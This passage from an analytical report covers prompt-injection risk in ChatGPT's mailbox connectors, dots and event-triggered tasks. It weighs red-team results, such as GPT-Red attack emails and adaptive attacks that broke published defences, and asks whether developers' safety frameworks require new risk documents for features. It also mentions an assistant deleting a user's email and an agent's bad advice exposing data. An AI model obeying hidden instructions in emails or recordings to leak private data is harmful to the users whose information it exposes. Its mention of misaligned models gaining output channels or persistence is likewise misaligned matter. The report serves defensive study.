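The two controls rate low for different reasons. Syncing pinned chats gives the model no new text, data or tools. Healthcare Public Data brings in text written by outsiders and sends search terms to another organisation. A doctor who searched for a rare disease together with a patient's home town could reveal something private, and OpenAI tells users not to include protected health information. But the plugin cannot fetch a patient's chart, so a hostile sentence in a trial record could be used to steal little beyond what the doctor had typed or another connected app had supplied. The plugin's name might worry people more than a notice about several Google accounts, though the notice deserves more concern.

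### Whether models now resist enough

The three parts would matter much less if models refused nearly all hidden instructions, and this objection has become stronger over the past year. OpenAI reports that 0.21% of indirect injections, about one in 480, succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in its automated tests, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped its older connector test because recent models score so close to perfect that the test no longer separates them.

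OpenAI also tested dots and published the results in an appendix added to the card on the day they launched. The safety post describes the protections but doesn't include these measurements. In one test, each dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The attacks tried to obtain private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red was given the dot's rules on confirmation, the details of its task and descriptions of its tools, which is more information than most real attackers would have. None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote one email in response to the dot's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

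These are the strongest results for any ChatGPT feature, but they do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the 2,638 attempts were independent, the results would still be consistent with a success rate of about 0.1%. The attempts came from 100 chains of related emails, so the uncertainty is greater. One email in three in the bulk test was hostile, which made attacks unusually easy to notice. A real attacker could send one plausible invoice among hundreds of genuine emails.

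Human testers posing as colleagues, marketplaces and automated agents found some weaknesses. Their early attempts led OpenAI to change its rules on sensitive disclosures and confirmations, and it then retested selected cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still addressing known vulnerabilities. It considered the launch appropriate because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive prompt from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. However, many users may write permissive prompts because OpenAI advertises dots as agents that can handle everything.

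Willison applies a stricter standard, arguing that in web application security, stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade". Even Astra's score leaves a gap by this standard. Event-triggered tasks are limited to 30 an hour. If an attacker made 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 68% at Sol's 3.77% failure rate and 6% at Astra's 0.21%. Over a day, or 720 attempts, Astra's figure would rise to 78%. Real attempts would not be independent, so the true figures should be lower.

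Past tests of this kind also give reason for caution. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper that Willison summarises, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Its researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attackers that could adapt to each defence. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human testers defeated all 12.

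Later measurements depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, an attacker had a 78.6% chance of getting through at least once without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. A result from one product may therefore be a poor guide to another, and Astra's email results can't be assumed to hold for every ChatGPT feature.

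Dziemian and colleagues ran a larger test with people as the attackers. In their competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant throughout, so participants did not seem to run out of ideas. They could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, so their success rates were higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve with one message. The models are also a generation or more old. On a later set of attacks from the same contest series, OpenAI estimates a success rate of 8.5% against Astra over 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% against Sol.

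Defences that do not depend on the model have worked best against prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Only a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user received it, prevented all leaks across 15,000 attacks. The researchers had planted the secrets, which probably made them easier to filter. A filter for a real mailbox would have to recognise a salary or a diagnosis that nobody had listed beforehand.

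The verdicts on dots and mailbox connectors are less alarming than they would have been in 2025 because better models have made attacks much less likely to work. Better models do not reduce what a successful attack can reach, though, and OpenAI seems to expect some attacks to succeed. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

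Willison's grade is fair for a system that guards something irreplaceable. Banks accept that fraud detection misses some cases, but they can often refund the customer, while nobody can take back a leaked medical history. Stopping 99.79% of attacks may be more than enough when the risk is spam in a summary, but it is reasonable to want a rule in software as well when the system handles health records.

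### Demonstrations and actual harm

Researchers staged most of the attacks behind these verdicts, using their own accounts and planted data. A sceptic could argue that the features have made new attacks possible but have not changed the harm people actually suffer.

The record so far gives the sceptic some support. In August 2025 Willison predicted a major breach within six months, and in September he told the Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". The data thefts he describes in later notes, up to August 2026, were still carried out by researchers. He had also predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026, and wrote in August of that year that he would dearly like to be proved wrong.

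There is some real exploitation, though. Microsoft has observed companies planting instructions in assistants to get themselves recommended. OpenAI has written about the most effective real-world attacks, which suggests it has seen attempts outside its own tests. Neither case shows that an ordinary user has lost money or private data through a connector.

People attacked through an AI assistant might not know it. In most scenarios in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted only if the assistant's final answer gave no sign of it, and 8,648 attempts still succeeded. Tools often keep a record of what the assistant did, but the record can be too long and complicated for people to check. Widespread financial theft through assistants seems unlikely to have gone undetected, because customers notice missing money and investigators look for a common cause. Quiet theft of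 information from a few valuable targets is much harder to rule out.

Accidents are more clearly documented. The OpenClaw assistant that deleted its user's email did damage without an attacker. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks* describes an incident at Meta in which an engineer acted on an agent's bad advice, believing that it came from a qualified colleague. This exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours to employees who had no permission to see it, though Meta reported that nobody had accessed the data improperly. Neither the trifecta nor Meta's Rule of Two would have flagged the agent, because it caused the problem by giving an answer that a person trusted.

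## When a new feature calls for a new document

OpenAI probably broke no published promise when it announced the Gmail connector without a risk report. The largest AI developers have committed to reassess their models when certain things change, and the EU and California have added their own rules. Under some of these rules, a new tool or feature can be a reason for a new assessment, but only if it affects dangers on the scale of a biological attack, which is far more serious than the theft of someone's email.

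### What sets off a new assessment

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, dates from 15 April 2025, seven weeks before the first mailbox connector. The policy covers every frontier model, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model. OpenAI's examples of such changes are letting customers retrain the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and adding "significant new features". A new feature counts only if it makes OpenAI's existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Those reports cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

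Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not require a new report when a feature is released. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses a single model if that model is significantly more capable than those already covered, or if a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks. An advantage of regular reports is that nobody has to decide whether a new connector is significant enough to require one.

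Google also ties reassessment to the model. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, the company assesses a new frontier model before its public release. It reassesses a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs much better, and if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Google looks for such changes after post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Connecting Gemini to a new household device may need no training, in which case this procedure would not prompt a check.

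The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, comes closest to mentioning connectors. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks "has been materially undermined". Examples include "access to additional tools" and material changes in the model's use or its "integrations into AI systems". The chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems such as ChatGPT, but signatories accept that they should consider the software a model may be built into, as far as they can foresee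 it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets both the Californian and the European rules.

OpenAI's wording is looser than the European code's on a point that matters for features. The code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. Affordances are, roughly, what a model's tools and surroundings allow it to do. OpenAI writes that it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and leaves out affordances.

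Access to a mailbox gives a model a new affordance but does not make it more capable. This exemption would therefore apply under OpenAI's wording but not the code's. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of a fuller framework, which may follow the code more closely.

### Mailbox connectors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the only one of these texts that applied to the company when it added mailbox connectors to deep research on 4 June 2025. The European code came out five weeks later, and SB 53 was not yet law.

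A Gmail connector is a significant new feature in the ordinary sense, but it does not make a model better at designing a pathogen, finding security flaws or doing AI research, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its existing reports still applied. Its internal Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group considered connectors.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in the three tracked areas and its reasons for going ahead. Such a report on the Gmail connector might have helped users little, because it could have covered biological weapons in detail without mentioning instructions hidden in emails.

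A new feature could make an older report out of date by weakening a safety argument behind it. OpenAI lists arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, cannot cause severe harm. One is that the model "lacks access to output channels or mechanisms to persist" for long enough. Write actions give a model output channels, and memory and scheduled tasks help it to persist. If OpenAI relied on this argument for any of its models, these features weakened it. Readers may not be able to check whether it did, because OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards.

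On 12 August 2025, ChatGPT began to search connected Gmail accounts automatically in ordinary chat. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models had taken effect ten days earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5 between those dates, so the duties applied to that model from the start. The Gmail change gave GPT-5 a new tool in a widely used product, but OpenAI would have had to update its report only if reading email undermined its safety case on weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or loss of control.

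### Event-triggered tasks

By the time OpenAI released event-triggered tasks on 25 August 2026, the Californian and European rules also applied. On 2 August, the Commission had gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Event triggers changed what starts the model but not the trained network, so they are hard to describe as a substantial modification under SB 53. They fit the European examples better, because a model that runs whenever an email arrives has a new use and a new integration. But leaking the translator's price list to a stranger is not a systemic risk, so OpenAI probably had no duty to update its report.

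The nearest idea in OpenAI's framework is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI calls this a research category, which means it studies the danger but has not set a threshold for it. The category matters only for models that have already reached a "High" or "Critical" level in one of the three tracked areas, for which OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. A task that summarises one email falls far short of long-range autonomy, although a dot that works alone for weeks comes closer.

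OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, has since reached that level, so a newer version may apply to dots.

Even an update required by the European code might never have reached the public, because signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must also keep a detailed description of how each model is built into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another, and provide it if the AI Office asks. OpenAI may therefore have a document that users cannot read explaining how ChatGPT's connectors, memory and tasks fit together.

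### Why data theft falls outside

All five texts concern harm on a very large scale.

| Text | Version or date | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Risks such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
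| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Severe harm in four areas, and lesser but significant harm in two of them |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | 10 July 2025 | Systemic risks from the most advanced models |
| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | In force since January 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, and data theft through a connector would meet only some of them. The theft is plausible, since researchers have done it repeatedly, and measurable, since OpenAI measures it. The harm can also be irreversible. But it is not severe by OpenAI's definition, and it probably isn't "net new", as OpenAI requires, because criminals were stealing email long before 2021, the year OpenAI suggests for the comparison.

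OpenAI sets a high threshold for its framework so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers lesser harms. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework for not meeting the criteria, and said it would address the issue through its rules for models and by investigating misuse. Anthropic and Google also refer to other policies for risks below their thresholds. This division is sensible, since advice about Gmail doesn't belong in a report on engineered pandemics. But in their frameworks the companies promise to publish something about the largest risks and make no such promise about the others.

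Some data theft could reach the $1 billion figure. If an attack cost each victim $1,000, it would need a million victims to do $1 billion in damage, compared with 200 million to do $200 billion. A hostile email that made each assistant forward it to the user's contacts could in principle spread that widely. Nassi and colleagues argued that such a worm was possible in Gemini, though nobody has seen one in the wild.

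A large loss might not be enough, because it must also fall into one of OpenAI's risk categories. OpenAI defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Copying a user's bank statements to a stranger resembles theft. But if the assistant did this because of a hidden instruction, a lawyer could argue that its conduct was not autonomous, since it was carrying out someone else's plan. OpenAI does not settle the point in the document.

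The European code is stronger once harm has happened, so European officials are more likely to receive a document about a connector after a serious incident than before one. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of it. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to property or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Either deadline could apply to a mass theft of email through a connector.

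### Features held back in Europe

OpenAI has repeatedly treated European users differently, according to its release notes. Some entries exclude "Europe", while others name the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK.

| Feature | What OpenAI did in Europe |
|---|---|
| Saved memories, April 2024 | Excluded it, along with Korea |
| GitHub in deep research, May 2025 | Excluded Plus and Pro users at first |
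| References to past chats, April 2025 | Added them a month later, off by default |
| File services in ordinary chat, June 2025 | Excluded Pro users |
| Custom MCP connectors in chat search, July 2025 | Excluded Pro users |
| Computer History, August 2026 | Excluded users for a week, then added Pro |
| Dots, September 2026 | Excluded Pro users |

The entries give no reason, though OpenAI sometimes explains a limit. When it released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, OpenAI noted that the model could not run in the United Arab Emirates for customers who need their data processed there, and that this restriction depended on where the model runs, not where the user is.

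Data protection law is the most likely explanation. The AI Act cannot fully explain the pattern because it does not apply in Switzerland or the UK. All three territories have similar laws on personal data, and every feature in the table reads or stores material that may be personal. Korea, which OpenAI left out in 2024, also has a strict privacy law. A one-week delay, as with Computer History, would be consistent with a company finishing its data protection impact assessment.

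Other evidence points the other way. OpenAI listed no regional limit when it added iCloud Mail and Calendar, which hold data at least as private as a GitHub account does. It released Finances and Health only in the US, probably in part because they depend on American banks and medical records. Some of the European gaps may also be ordinary staged launches.

Privacy law may be why Europeans have a better default for memory, but it has not given them better public documents, because a company can complete an impact assessment without publishing it.

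### What 30 agents disclose

Other companies also publish little about the risks of their products. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, reviewed public information on 30 agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business agents. Only four had safety documents written specifically for the agent. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent is a document of this kind.

The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in total. The index's website lists 227 as missing, while the University of Cambridge's summary gives 198. The difference may reflect later corrections or a different way of counting. Either way, developers had disclosed roughly five-sixths of the information.

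The total counts basic facts about a product alongside safety test results, so the count of four agents is a better guide to safety documentation than the overall share of missing items. The researchers concluded that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

The index misses internal documents. It also covers whole products, so it can record that ChatGPT agent has a system card but not whether each later feature came with a warning. A product could keep its good entry while its developer added email access, memory and scheduled tasks.

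### The developers' case

Developers could defend releasing features without new safety documents on three grounds: features ship too often to document each one, the model's card already covers them, and detail would help attackers. Their frameworks support each argument to some extent, although those frameworks mainly cover models.

OpenAI made 19 announcements in its ChatGPT release notes between 1 and 30 October 2026, and 16 more on 29 September alone. Writing a system card for each would be impractical, and few people would read them all. But most of the October entries covered things like new voices, slide decks and usage limits.

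About five updates changed what ChatGPT could read, send or do by itself. OpenAI added iCloud Mail, let people text their dots, extended Finances to free users and gave GPT-6 Pro several agents that can work in parallel. It also added audio uploads, which are easy to overlook. The model receives a meeting recording as a transcript, so anyone who spoke in the meeting could have read out an instruction to it.

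That makes roughly one release a week that needed a few sentences on risk. OpenAI included a few in its release note on texting a dot.

The argument that an existing card is enough has some official support. The European code does not require companies to repeat assessments that still fit a model's systemic risks. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse earlier ones. Reuse works well for weapons risks, since connecting a model to a calendar doesn't change its knowledge of chemistry.

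Relying on an existing card for a later feature works less well for hidden instructions. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, training against attacks through email gave much weaker protection against the strongest attack through the calendar. A card can cover a later feature only if the developer has checked that the card's results carry over.

OpenAI reports connector tests in its cards for new models, which come out every few months. In each new card, it could also list the features added since the last one and state which of them the tests covered. This would fit the companies' habits better than a separate report for each feature, although people would still have to wait for the next model to get this information.

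Secrecy is the strongest of the three defences while a weakness remains unfixed. If OpenAI had described ShadowLeak publicly in July 2025, before fixing it, criminals would have had a working method for stealing email. Anthropic reserves the right to remove information that "could be exploited to cause harm" from its Risk Reports. In an October 2024 passage on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described balancing transparency against the need to protect "sensitive security details".

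This justifies leaving out the wording of an attack or the gap in a filter, but not the existence of a risk that attackers have known about since 2023. Attack success rates are a harder case, because an attacker would know where to start after seeing a table that shows the calendar is much weaker than email. Google published such a table for the model without its extra safeguards, and OpenAI published its results for dots on launch day.

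Anthropic has a workable rule for cases in between. It commits to disclosing each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and aims to briefly explain why it was made. If OpenAI had followed that rule when it launched the Gmail connector, it could have told users whether it had tested the connector against hidden instructions in email, without revealing the details.
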